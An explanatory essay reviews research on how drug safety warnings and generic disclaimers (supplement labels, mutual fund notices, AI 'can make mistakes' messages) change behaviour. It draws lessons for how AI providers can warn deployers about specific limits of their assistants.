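A doctor who understands a warning may still prescribe as before, and prescription records can show how often that happens. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of the effects of FDA warnings about drugs already on sale. The studies covered 16 drugs or drug classes, and a third of the studies were about antidepressants. Some warnings had a strong and immediate effect, but many had a delayed effect or none.

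The effect of a warning depended largely on what the FDA asked doctors to do. When it advised them to monitor patients more closely, for example with blood tests, monitoring rose only modestly and briefly, although doctors generally prescribed less of the drug. Use fell especially far after warnings about one specific drug. Doctors also responded to warnings against prescribing two drugs together, but often took months or years to do so, according to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). After warnings about one group of patients, doctors often prescribed less to other groups as well.

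Dusetzina (2011), in conference slides with the same title, added that patients and physicians were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. That could explain both the spillover and the missing tests. A doctor who has heard only that a drug is risky may prescribe less of it to everyone and order no extra tests for patients who stay on it.

Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, reanalysed published British data to estimate how far prescribing had moved from its earlier trend a year after each warning. Prescribing fell by an average of 34% when the regulator restricted what a drug could be used for, but by only 11% when it asked doctors to "be aware" of a risk without recommending any action. The average fall was 47% after letters sent directly to doctors, compared with 13% after items in drug bulletins.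 Some of those letters announced that a drug was leaving the market, which would reduce prescribing however doctors heard about it. Among restrictions alone, the fall was still larger after letters (42%) than after bulletin items (17%), but the confidence intervals overlap.

Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, found much smaller effects. They studied advisories from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US, excluding any issued within six months of another intervention. After 20 advisories that did not concern doses, use of the drugs was on average 5.8% lower than predicted. Advisories with explicit prescribing advice had no greater effect than the rest, which seems to contradict the British result. However, the study counted a recommendation to consider a drug's risk when prescribing as explicit advice, which a doctor can follow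 without changing any prescriptions.

The 5.8% is probably closer to what an ordinary warning achieves by itself, because researchers tend to study famous drug scares. In the British review, 26 of the 40 studies covered only four classes of drug.

### Cisapride and dangerous combinations

Cisapride, a drug for night-time heartburn, could cause life-threatening heart rhythms in patients who had certain other diseases or took certain other drugs, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA declared it contraindicated for those patients and added the contraindication to the boxed warning, and the manufacturer sent a letter to health professionals.

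*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before the warning with the year after it, using the records of two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The table gives the percentage of cisapride users who had a contraindication.

| Site | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
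| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

Smalley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's action had "no material effect" on contraindicated use. They found that such use fell only slightly even among patients who started the drug after the warning, so reluctance to change an established treatment can't be the main explanation.

The percentages may slightly understate the response, because the number of cisapride users in the study also fell by about a tenth, from 24,840 to 22,459. Unless the sites had fewer members, the number of patients at risk probably fell by more than the table suggests. But if doctors stopped prescribing cisapride at nearly the same rate whether or not it was safe for the patient, they had become warier of the drug without applying the contraindication.

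Studies of warnings about dangerous drug combinations are more encouraging. *Impact of cisapride label changes on codispensing of contraindicated medications* (Guo, Curkendall and colleagues, 2003) used insurance claims for 38,757 patients and found that 3.6% of cisapride prescriptions overlapped with a contraindicated drug. That share fell by about one percentage point, or more than a quarter, after the June 1998 warning. Two label changes in 1995 had no significant effect. *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (Guo, Jones and colleagues, 2000), which had a co-author at the manufacturer, Janssen, analyzed the same number of patients and reported reductions of 30% after June 1998 and 15% after October 1995. The evidence for a 1995 effect therefore depends on the statistical method.

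These results are compatible with the table because Smalley and colleagues counted every contraindication, including heart conditions and other diseases, whereas Guo and colleagues counted only drug combinations. A combination is easier to catch because somebody may see both prescriptions. In the earlier analysis, the same pharmacy dispensed both drugs in 97% of the overlaps, but the same physician had prescribed both in only 51%. A doctor treating a chest infection may not know that a colleague has prescribed cisapride, but the pharmacist can look it up.

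By the end of 1999, cisapride had been associated with 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, including 80 deaths, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000). Janssen took the drug off general sale in the US in July 2000.

### Troglitazone and the liver tests

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could damage the liver. The FDA let doctors keep prescribing it but told them to test patients' blood for early signs of damage. Between 1997 and 1999 the agency raised the number of tests required in the first year of treatment from none to six, then eight, then 12, with a letter to doctors each time.

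Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001) describes a JAMA study in which the share of patients who had a liver test before starting the drug rose from 15% to 44.6%. In the last of the four periods, 33.4% had a follow-up test after one month, but only 13% did after five months of continuous use. Fewer than 5% of patients had all the required tests.

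The newsletter comes from Public Citizen, a campaign group that had already told readers not to take the drug, but the JAMA researchers were about as critical, finding no "meaningful or sustained improvement" in testing.

Having every test is a demanding standard. If a patient had an independent 90% chance of getting each of 12 tests, the chance of getting all of them would be 28%. But that doesn't explain the 13% at five months. A doctor can stop a drug with one decision, whereas monthly testing requires the doctor, the patient and the laboratory to act every month. The FDA responded to poor testing by asking for more tests, and troglitazone left the market in March 2000.

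### Two warnings about antipsychotics in Scotland

Doctors sometimes give antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia who are agitated or aggressive. The benefits are limited, and the drugs raise the risk of stroke and death. In 2009 they were causing an estimated 1,800 deaths a year among people with dementia in the UK.

The British regulator, the MHRA, warned doctors about antipsychotics in March 2004 and again in March 2009. In *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, Guthrie, Clark and colleagues (2013) calculated the percentage of patients aged 65 and over with a recorded diagnosis of dementia who received an antipsychotic in each quarter from 2001 to 2011. The study covered 87 Scottish general practices, which had 1,912 such patients at the start and 3,478 at the end.

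A simple comparison of averages before and after 2004 would be misleading, because prescribing was already rising. Segmented regression deals with this by fitting a straight line to the period before the warning and letting both the height and the slope of the line change afterwards. For one warning in quarter *T*, the model is

*Y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *T*)

where *Y* is the percentage of patients on an antipsychotic and *t* counts the quarters from the start. The last two terms apply only after the warning. The starting level is *a*, the original slope is *b*, the sudden jump or drop is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*.

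Before the 2004 letter, prescribing was rising by 0.61 percentage points a quarter. It then fell suddenly by 5.94 points (95% confidence interval 5.23 to 6.64), and the slope dropped by 0.54, to an almost flat +0.07 points a quarter. A year after the letter, prescribing was therefore 5.94 + 4 × 0.54 = 8.1 points lower than it would have been if the old trend had continued. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, because the method can't show whether the trend would have continued or whether something else happened at the same moment.

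| | March 2004 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Letter marked "Urgent message" to all prescribers | Item in a bulletin with limited circulation |
| Advice | Do not use risperidone or olanzapine for behavioural symptoms of dementia; review patients already on a drug of this type | Weigh the risks and benefits of risperidone for each patient; consider the risk of stroke before treating |
| Immediate change in share of patients on an antipsychotic | −5.9 points | None |
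| Slope before, per quarter | +0.61 points | +0.07 points |
| Slope after, per quarter | +0.07 points | −0.44 points |
| Patients starting an antipsychotic | Immediate drop | Gradual decline |
| Patients stopping one | Immediate rise | No significant change |

The changes in prescribing matched the wording of each warning. In 2004 the MHRA asked for reviews of existing patients, and more patients stopped treatment. Within a quarter, use of risperidone fell from 12.5% to 5.6% of patients and use of olanzapine fell from 3.3% to 1.5%. Other antipsychotics only partly replaced them. The 2009 bulletin covered what to consider before treatment, and only the number of patients starting treatment fell.

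The share of patients prescribed these drugs fell from 18.4% in early 2009 to 13.5% two years later, but Guthrie and colleagues believe the bulletin had a small effect at best. A European report, an English dementia strategy and a government-commissioned review of the drugs all appeared between December 2008 and November 2009, and any of them could have caused a gradual decline. It is much harder to find another explanation for a drop of six points in a single quarter.

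Guthrie and colleagues can't separate the effect of clearer instructions from that of wider delivery, because the letter had both. The letter's warning was also new, while the bulletin extended a known risk to the rest of the antipsychotics. To separate the effects of instructions and delivery, the regulator would have had to send some doctors a letter without instructions and others a bulletin with them. The British review comes closest to this by comparing letters and bulletins that both restricted a drug's use, but those warnings concerned different drugs and dangers.

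The MHRA does not seem to have chosen how to deliver drug warnings by how serious the harm was. In the same quarter as the 2009 bulletin, seven other drug warnings went to health professionals by direct letter, and Guthrie and colleagues judged that none of them involved harm on the scale of that caused by antipsychotics in dementia.

England got the same 2009 warning, but its health department also committed to cutting antipsychotic prescribing for dementia by two-thirds in two years. The share of English dementia patients on an antipsychotic fell from 17.0% in 2006 to 6.8% in 2011. In the Scottish practices, which had no such target, it fell only from 16.9% to 13.5% over the same period. But the number of people with a recorded dementia diagnosis more than doubled in England over those years. If none of the newly recorded patients took an antipsychotic, doubling the total would have brought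 17% down to 8.5% without anyone stopping the drugs. The English target may have helped, but these figures can't show how much.

A direct letter to doctors can also fail to change prescribing. In September 2015 European regulators wrote to doctors that mirabegron, a drug for overactive bladder, was contraindicated in patients with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* (Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues, 2018) found no immediate change across 7,408 practices. The drug's share of bladder prescriptions grew by 0.29 percentage points a month before the letter and by 0.26 after it. Only 1.8% of practices had a clear immediate decrease, and 1.9% had an increase.

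The researchers had only totals for each practice, so they could have missed doctors who stopped the drug for the few patients with very high blood pressure. But the letter recommended no alternative, and the older drugs for the condition can cause confusion and other side effects in elderly people. Many patients had probably tried one already.

### New patients and existing ones

Some patients and doctors have linked montelukast, an asthma drug, to depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts, but the evidence that it causes them is mixed. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning and advised doctors to decide case by case whether to use it for asthma.

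*Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) applied segmented regression to insurance claims for roughly 600,000 to 750,000 US asthma patients a month. Before the warning, 5.8 of every 1,000 patients not taking montelukast started it each month. After the warning, that rate immediately fell by 1.7, or nearly 30%, and stayed low. The share of all asthma patients taking the drug fell much less, from 160 per 1,000 to about 152 by the end of 2022.

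Existing patients had reasons to continue taking montelukast. Those who had taken it for years without a change of mood had some evidence that it was safe for them, and many had started it because other treatments failed. Some patients and their doctors may never have heard of the warning. The Dusetzina review had likewise found larger effects on new prescriptions than on existing ones.

The warning came in the same month as the first pandemic restrictions, when people were seeing doctors less. Shanmugam and colleagues found that use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept rising, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain the decline in overall montelukast use. This is weaker evidence against the pandemic causing the fall in new montelukast prescriptions, because it covers total use of the other medicines, but that fall lasted long after clinics reopened.

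Use declined in every age group, but more abruptly in children, whose reactions had received particular press attention. Shanmugam and colleagues take this as a sign that the FDA may find it hard to aim a warning at one subgroup.

### When doctors avoid a useful drug

Varenicline helps people stop smoking. After reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among users, the FDA issued a first warning in November 2007, a public health advisory in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the number of users per quarter in the US veterans' health system fell 69% within a year of the advisory, from 32,581 to 10,182. Prescriptions in Medicaid fell by 38%.

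After newspaper reports and a hearing in Congress, the veterans' system repeated the warning to its own clinicians and made them assess patients for suicide risk before prescribing. Desai and colleagues think this explains the larger drop.

In 2016 a large trial found that the drug did not significantly increase psychiatric side effects compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December. Two years later, the veterans' system had 18,909 users a quarter, still far below its peak, while Medicaid prescriptions had risen above their earlier peak. A warning may therefore be harder to undo once an organisation builds it into its own rules, although two health systems are limited evidence.

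Desai and colleagues estimate that the lost treatment in the veterans' system may have led to 454 deaths. They assume that use would otherwise have stayed at its 2008 level, which gives 411,712 additional patients, and that about 5% of those would have quit smoking for good. They take the death rate from a different programme. They counted patients once for each quarter of treatment, so the 411,712 may include some people several times. They also cite a British study that found no difference in deaths over two years between varenicline and nicotine replacement. The estimate of 454 deaths is best treated as an illustration, but steering smokers away from the more effective treatment very likely harmed them.

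The antidepressant warning is much more bitterly disputed. In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, and later extended it to young adults. An FDA analysis of 372 trials with nearly 100,000 participants found a significantly raised risk only in people under 18. It found no sign of a raised risk in people over 24, and an apparent protective effect in those aged 65 or more. Fornaro, Anastasia and colleagues (2019) use these results in *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* to argue that the FDA should lift the warning, at least for adults.

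According to Desai and colleagues, antidepressant prescriptions for children and adolescents fell from 4.1 million in 2002–03 to 2.8 million in 2006–07. The FDA had expected more patients to receive talking therapy, but Fornaro and colleagues report that this did not happen and that doctors diagnosed depression less often. They also describe two patients in their twenties who refused antidepressants because of what they had read and later attempted suicide. Both recovered after accepting treatment.

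Two cases can't show that a national warning causes deaths, and Fornaro and colleagues concede that a rise in suicides after a fall in prescribing wouldn't prove that one caused the other. Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* describes broader evidence, a systematic review from October 2024 which concluded that the warnings may have reduced mental health care and increased both drug poisonings and suicide deaths.

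The raised risk for under-18s is real, though, and a warning that leads a family to watch a child more carefully in the first weeks of treatment may prevent a death that no study will record. Many things besides prescribing also affect national suicide trends. There is strong evidence that the warnings reduced treatment, but only suggestive evidence that they caused more deaths than they prevented. The case against them is plausible because the FDA wanted closer monitoring, and doctors are much more likely to respond to such advice by prescribing less than by monitoring more.

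Warnings can have mixed effects on health even when doctors do as the regulator intended. In the few British studies that measured health outcomes, the harms regulators were trying to prevent fell by an average of 10%, while unintended harms, such as bleeding from a substitute painkiller, rose by 7%.

### How far this applies to AI deployers

The warnings that worked best asked doctors for a specific action they could complete once. The provider of the customer-service assistant can do the same by telling shops to block pasted emails. If it tells them to read a sample of the assistant's replies every month, most will probably let this lapse, as doctors did with liver tests. Deployers have an advantage over doctors, because software can run a test every night without anyone remembering to order it. The provider could supply the test ready to run, so that the shop only has to switch it on once.

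Existing deployments are likely to be the hardest to change. A shop that has accepted pasted emails for six months without a complaint is much like a patient who feels fine on montelukast. The provider should therefore tell shops about limits before launch where possible. When it discovers a new limit, it should explicitly ask shops to review what they already run, as the MHRA did with dementia patients in 2004. Because one engineer can change a setting for every conversation at once, a good response could be faster and more complete than in medicine, but an engineer who ignores the message leaves all of that shop's customers exposed.

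An AI provider should find it easier than a drug regulator to deliver warnings directly, because the provider has a list of its customers. But the address on file may belong to someone in accounts, and other companies may have built the assistant into products the provider doesn't know about. A warning could instead appear when an engineer connects the order database. Prescribing software shows doctors similar alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that 8 of 13 randomised trials found a benefit for prescribing, compared with 50 of 56 studies that only compared one period with another. This gap is a reason to discount the other before-and-after results for drug warnings too.

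A check on how a shop configures its AI assistant would closely resemble the pharmacist's role in catching cisapride combinations. The model's provider may know that a feature is risky without knowing that the shop uses it, and the shop may know its own settings without having read about the risk. The check works best where both facts are available, which here is the control panel where the shop configures the assistant.

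The effect of a warning also depends on the alternatives. Dusetzina noted in her slides that use of a specific drug fell faster when doctors had something else to prescribe, and in the British data prescriptions of substitutes rose by an average of 28% after a warning. Likewise, a shop that can't connect its database to this assistant may buy a rival product whose maker has published no limits, perhaps because it ran no tests. The provider can reduce that risk by offering a safer way to do the same job, such as a form that takes a customer's order number and returns the delivery date without using the model.

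The evidence on repeating warnings applies less well to AI. Repeated drug warnings had larger effects but often took a year or more, and by then an AI provider may have replaced the model. Attaching the current limits to each new version would be better than sending reminders about an old one.

Any provider that writes its warnings too broadly risks spillover. If it warns that the assistant "may disclose personal data", some shops will stop using the assistant even for questions about opening hours, and others will carry on as before. The provider should also announce the end of a limit as prominently as its beginning, since the veterans' clinics were slow to return to varenicline after the FDA cleared it.

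A provider could settle the question that the Scottish data leave open. Weatherburn and colleagues note that regulators can't withhold a warning from some doctors for research, but could compare an improved warning with the usual one. With 100 shops, the provider could warn all of them, choosing at random which 50 receive the warning by direct message and which 50 find it in the release notes. Within each group, half would get an explicit instruction to block pasted emails and half would get only a description of the leak. A month later, the provider could check the settings and tell any shops that hadn't blocked the emails to do so. With 50 shops on each side of a comparison, it could reliably detect only a large difference, roughly half of the shops complying versus three-quarters, but judging by the 2004 letter, differences of that size are possible.

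## Whether disclaimers change what people do

Unlike drug warnings, which alert doctors to a particular danger, most AI disclaimers state only that nobody has checked something or that any answer could be wrong. Bottles of vitamins, fish oil and herbal pills in the United States have carried a similar disclaimer since the 1990s, so researchers have a long record to study.

### The supplement label

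Under a 1994 law, a company can sell a dietary supplement in the US without FDA approval, and the company is responsible for the product's safety and effectiveness. It can also print loosely worded claims such as "supports heart health" if the label includes the sentence "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration" and a second one saying that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

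In a 2015 review for the journal Health Affairs, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston examined 11 studies of the disclaimer on supplements that the FDA has not evaluated the product. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, people either failed to notice the disclaimer or said that it did not change their view of the product. In randomised tests, people judged the products in much the same way whether or not they saw the disclaimer. Many who had seen it still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product.

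In the review's largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users agreed that a government agency must approve weight-loss and herbal products for effectiveness before anyone can sell them. The survey did not test the disclaimer, but supplement users were no better informed than non-users, despite having had far more chances to read it.

The claims that disclaimers are supposed to qualify influence people much more than the disclaimers do. Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025), in *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, showed 4,403 US adults labels for fish oil or for an invented supplement called Viadin H. About 40% of those who saw a heart claim on the Viadin H label thought the product would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with just over 20% of those who saw a brain claim. One fish oil label carried a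 claim that the product may reduce the risk of heart disease, with a note in smaller type on the back that the research was not conclusive. 60% of the people who saw this label expected fewer heart attacks, compared with 54% of those who saw no claim. Nobody saw the same claim without the small print, so its effect is unknown, but it did not cancel the effect of the claim.

Mason, Scammon and Fang (2007) directly compared the FDA disclaimer with a specific warning in two experiments, which *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) describes. In one, 78 supplement users read about an invented energy product. A warning that too large a serving could cause high blood pressure, a heart attack or a stroke made them think the product was less safe. They also thought it was more effective, perhaps because they assumed that anything so dangerous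 must be strong. The FDA disclaimer changed neither opinion. The other experiment, with 199 people and a diet product, had a similar result, except that the disclaimer improved existing supplement users' opinion of the product.

Green and Armstrong oppose mandatory disclaimers on principle, and they conclude more than their evidence supports. They reviewed 18 experiments and reported that government-mandated messages increased confusion in all of them. Yet in one study they describe, a disclaimer stating that two drug companies were unconnected cut wrong answers among doctors and pharmacists from 58% to 46%. They also ran their own experiment for a court case about dentists' advertisements in Florida. A disclaimer saying that official bodies did not recognise one dentist's credentials raised the share of people who recommended his less qualified competitor from 13% to 21%. Each group had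 only about 100 people, so a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

Even these critics accept that ordinary product warnings usually help. They cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which warnings raised safe behaviour by an average of 15.7%, although a third of the comparisons showed no improvement or a decline. The evidence against the supplement disclaimer therefore applies to one kind of statement, which names no danger and recommends no action.

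The FDA does not seem to rely heavily on the disclaimer either. In a letter the FDA published on December 11, 2025, its deputy commissioner Kyle Diamantas wrote that the agency had rarely, if ever, enforced the rule that the disclaimer must appear on every label panel that carries a claim. The agency will probably propose changing that rule, and judging by the 2015 review, few buyers would notice the change. The disclaimer must still appear somewhere on the label.

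### "Past performance does not guarantee future results"

Mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares, often advertise high past returns, although these are a very poor guide to future returns. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires their advertisements to carry a similar disclaimer, usually worded "Past performance does not guarantee future results."

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings*, concluded that the disclaimer required in fund advertisements was completely ineffective. They tested it on more than 500 students at two universities, according to Financial Advisor magazine. Some students saw an advertisement without a disclaimer, and others saw one with the required text, displayed more or less prominently. The required text reduced neither the students' willingness to invest nor the returns they expected. A stronger version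 began "Do not expect the fund's quoted past performance to continue in the future" and explained that funds that beat their competitors generally don't keep doing so. It worked better, but some students still favoured the funds with high past returns. The researchers conceded that the experiment probably overstated the stronger version's effect, since students in an experiment read more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

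The required wording may fail because investors already know that nobody can guarantee a return. When they read this in an advertisement, they may conclude that past performance is still a good sign of future returns, though not a guarantee.

Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, showed 167 people advertisements for two invented funds. Of those whose advertisements included the SEC's disclaimer about past performance, 81% recognised it afterwards, but it had no effect on which fund they preferred. Asked what the disclaimer meant, participants agreed most (7.0 on a nine-point scale) that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator". They agreed much less (4.3) that past performance is irrelevant, which is roughly what finance researchers believe.

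In a second experiment, with 120 people, moving the disclaimer to the top of the advertisement did not help, but rewording it did. A version stating that "mutual funds cannot perform any better than luck" and that past performance is irrelevant reduced people's stated likelihood of buying from 6.6 to 5.7 out of nine. In a third experiment, with 70 people, this version removed the preference for the fund with a longer run of good results. But when participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two funds, they still gave that fund $541, which was not statistically significantly different from the $604 it received under the SEC wording.

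In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker tried telling investors what to look at instead. Their 1,003 participants each chose one of four funds and earned a slightly larger bonus if its fees were lower, since low fees do predict better returns. The funds with the best past returns also had the highest fees. The table paraphrases three of the four statements participants saw.

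| Statement | Chose the best past returns | Chose the lowest fees |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance does not guarantee future results | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Investments go up and down, but fees are a permanent loss | 38.0% | 14.7% |
| Fees are the most important factor in a fund's performance | 32.7% | 17.9% |
| Some people go by past performance, but low-fee funds do best | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The last statement was the most effective. It names the mistake and gives the reader an alternative, much like a drug warning that recommends another treatment. Almost four in five people who read it still did not choose the cheapest fund. Experience may not correct the mistake either. *Persistence is futile*, by Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, reports three experiments with 1,600 people, in which participants kept chasing past returns through sixty decisions with feedback.

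An AI provider can make the same mistake as the SEC. "We cannot guarantee that the assistant will never disclose personal data" suggests that disclosure would be very rare. An online shop using the assistant would learn more from "The assistant disclosed a customer's address when our testers pasted in emails."

### Warnings that an AI can make mistakes

A user who sees a warning about an AI's answer could respond with skepticism (recognising that the answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) or reliance (letting it affect a decision). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false AI answers, separates these three responses. A user can be skeptical without checking, or can check and miss the error.

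All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, the end of this process, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it or took it seriously but could not find the mistake. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects.

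Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's warning, the best-known AI disclaimer. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read advice labelled as ChatGPT's supporting the other diagnosis. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

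The title slightly overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds that a student changed diagnosis or more than doubled them. The students were also already wary of ChatGPT, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. And because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake, and the trial did not measure whether students could tell good advice from bad. The warning may have made them think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning tended to explain why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

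In a 2025 experiment, Bo, Wan and Anderson measured whether people could tell good advice from bad. Blanchard and colleagues describe it as the most direct evidence so far. The 400 participants solved logic problems from the US law school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures, with advice from a language model that was sometimes wrong. Some saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. Others saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, or advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance (accepting good advice and rejecting bad). In some groups, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to trust the model.

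A disclaimer can reduce overreliance and still leave people worse off. Suppose the staff of an online shop review 100 replies drafted by the customer-service assistant, of which 10 are wrong. If they accept everything, they make the right decision 90 times. If a general disclaimer makes them nervous and they reject 20 replies at random, they reject 18 good ones and two bad ones on average. Overreliance has fallen, because they accept eight wrong replies instead of 10. But they make the right decision only 74 times (72 good replies accepted and two bad ones rejected).

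### Telling people where the AI fails

Staff who know where the errors are can catch many more of them with the same effort. Suppose eight of the 10 wrong replies are among 20 replies about returned goods. Staff who check 20 replies at random will find about two errors. If the provider has told them that the assistant is unreliable on returns, they can check those 20 instead and find eight.

In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested the effect of telling people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants worked with an AI to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The descriptions helped people catch the AI's errors and also led them to rely on it more where it was accurate. General disclaimers did not do both in the experiment by Bo and colleagues.

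This is promising but limited evidence for chatbots. The AI systems sorted items into categories, so a description such as "often wrong on this type of image" was easy to apply. A chatbot's failures are harder to describe, and users may not recognise that their question is in the risky group. Blanchard and colleagues point out that no study in their review compared a risky subject with a safer one in the same experiment. Nobody has shown, for instance, that people check a chatbot's medical answers more carefully than its travel tips because they know medicine is riskier.

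Experts need such descriptions too. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. But on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants without AI found the solution, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short training in how to write prompts. The training may have made people more confident in the model without showing them where it was weak.

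Doctors with much more training can be misled too. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the researchers planted serious errors in its suggestions, the physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. Neither trial tested a disclaimer, but a 20-hour course presumably warns people about AI errors at least as well as a one-sentence disclaimer would.

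Current models would make fewer of the mistakes in these experiments and might well solve the consultants' problem. That makes a general warning even less useful, because a user who checks ten answers and finds nothing wrong has good reason to stop checking. A specific description of a model's limits has to change with the model, or staff will keep checking returns and overlook the new version's mistakes.

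### Why people disregard disclaimers

Habituation is the most familiar explanation. People stop noticing what they see constantly, and a chatbot may display the same sentence under every conversation. This is plausible, but the experiments provide little direct evidence for it. Most people who saw the SEC disclaimer in Johnson and colleagues' experiment recognised it afterwards, so they had noticed it and still preferred the fund with the longer run of good results. The medical students may have seen the ChatGPT warning many times before the trial began, which would make habituation a better explanation there. Researchers could test this by following the same users for several weeks and changing the wording for half of them.

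People may also read a disclaimer as legal protection for the company, and so learn nothing from it about the product. The trade magazine MM&M reports that many consumers in the 2015 supplement review dismissed the label as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". Participants in the fund experiment similarly tended to agree that the SEC disclaimer meant the company had no legal duty to match its past returns.

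That reader has a point. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(disclaimer | unreliable) / P(disclaimer | reliable)

If every provider prints "AI can make mistakes", a deployer is certain to see the sentence whether or not a particular assistant has a fault, so reading it doesn't change the odds of a fault. Anyone who already knew that AI makes mistakes can therefore rationally ignore it. "The assistant revealed an address from a pasted email" does change the odds, because a provider whose assistant had never done so would be very unlikely to print it.

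Some readers may even take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the product more. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports this reaction from an August 2026 study in which 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in the information. But this evidence comes only from written comments, and the ratings can't support it. The study found no significant effect of disclaimer placement. On a five-point scale, participants rated the influence of a bold disclaimer at 3.40 and that of an absent one at 3.12, so many of them were probably not answering the question the study meant to ask. The AI paragraphs also gave general information about AI systems, rather than a chatbot's answers to the participants' own questions.

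Advertising research gives the honesty explanation somewhat better support. Green and Armstrong cite four experiments with 555 people. When people were not thinking hard about a product, weak negative information strengthened their good first impression of it. The supplement users who liked the diet product better after reading the FDA disclaimer may have reacted the same way. If so, a vague admission is riskier for users than a serious and specific one, since it can make a provider seem honest without giving them a reason to be careful.

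Rewording a disclaimer or showing it less often might help readers who have seen it so often that they no longer notice it, but only more specific content would help readers who have correctly judged that it contains no information.

### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to include disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" in many of their medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and checked the answers for disclaimers. The share of answers with one fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to just under 1% for the 2025 models. When they asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

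The disappearance of the disclaimers should do little harm if they had little effect. The trial with medical students suggests they had little effect, but medical students know more medicine than most people who ask a chatbot about a rash. The students also saw a fixed notice, whereas the disclaimers that disappeared were part of the chatbot's answer.

Expressing uncertainty within an answer can change how people use it. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. If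 a model uses such phrases only when it is uncertain, they help readers identify which answers to doubt, which "I am not a doctor" can't do because it is equally true of every answer.

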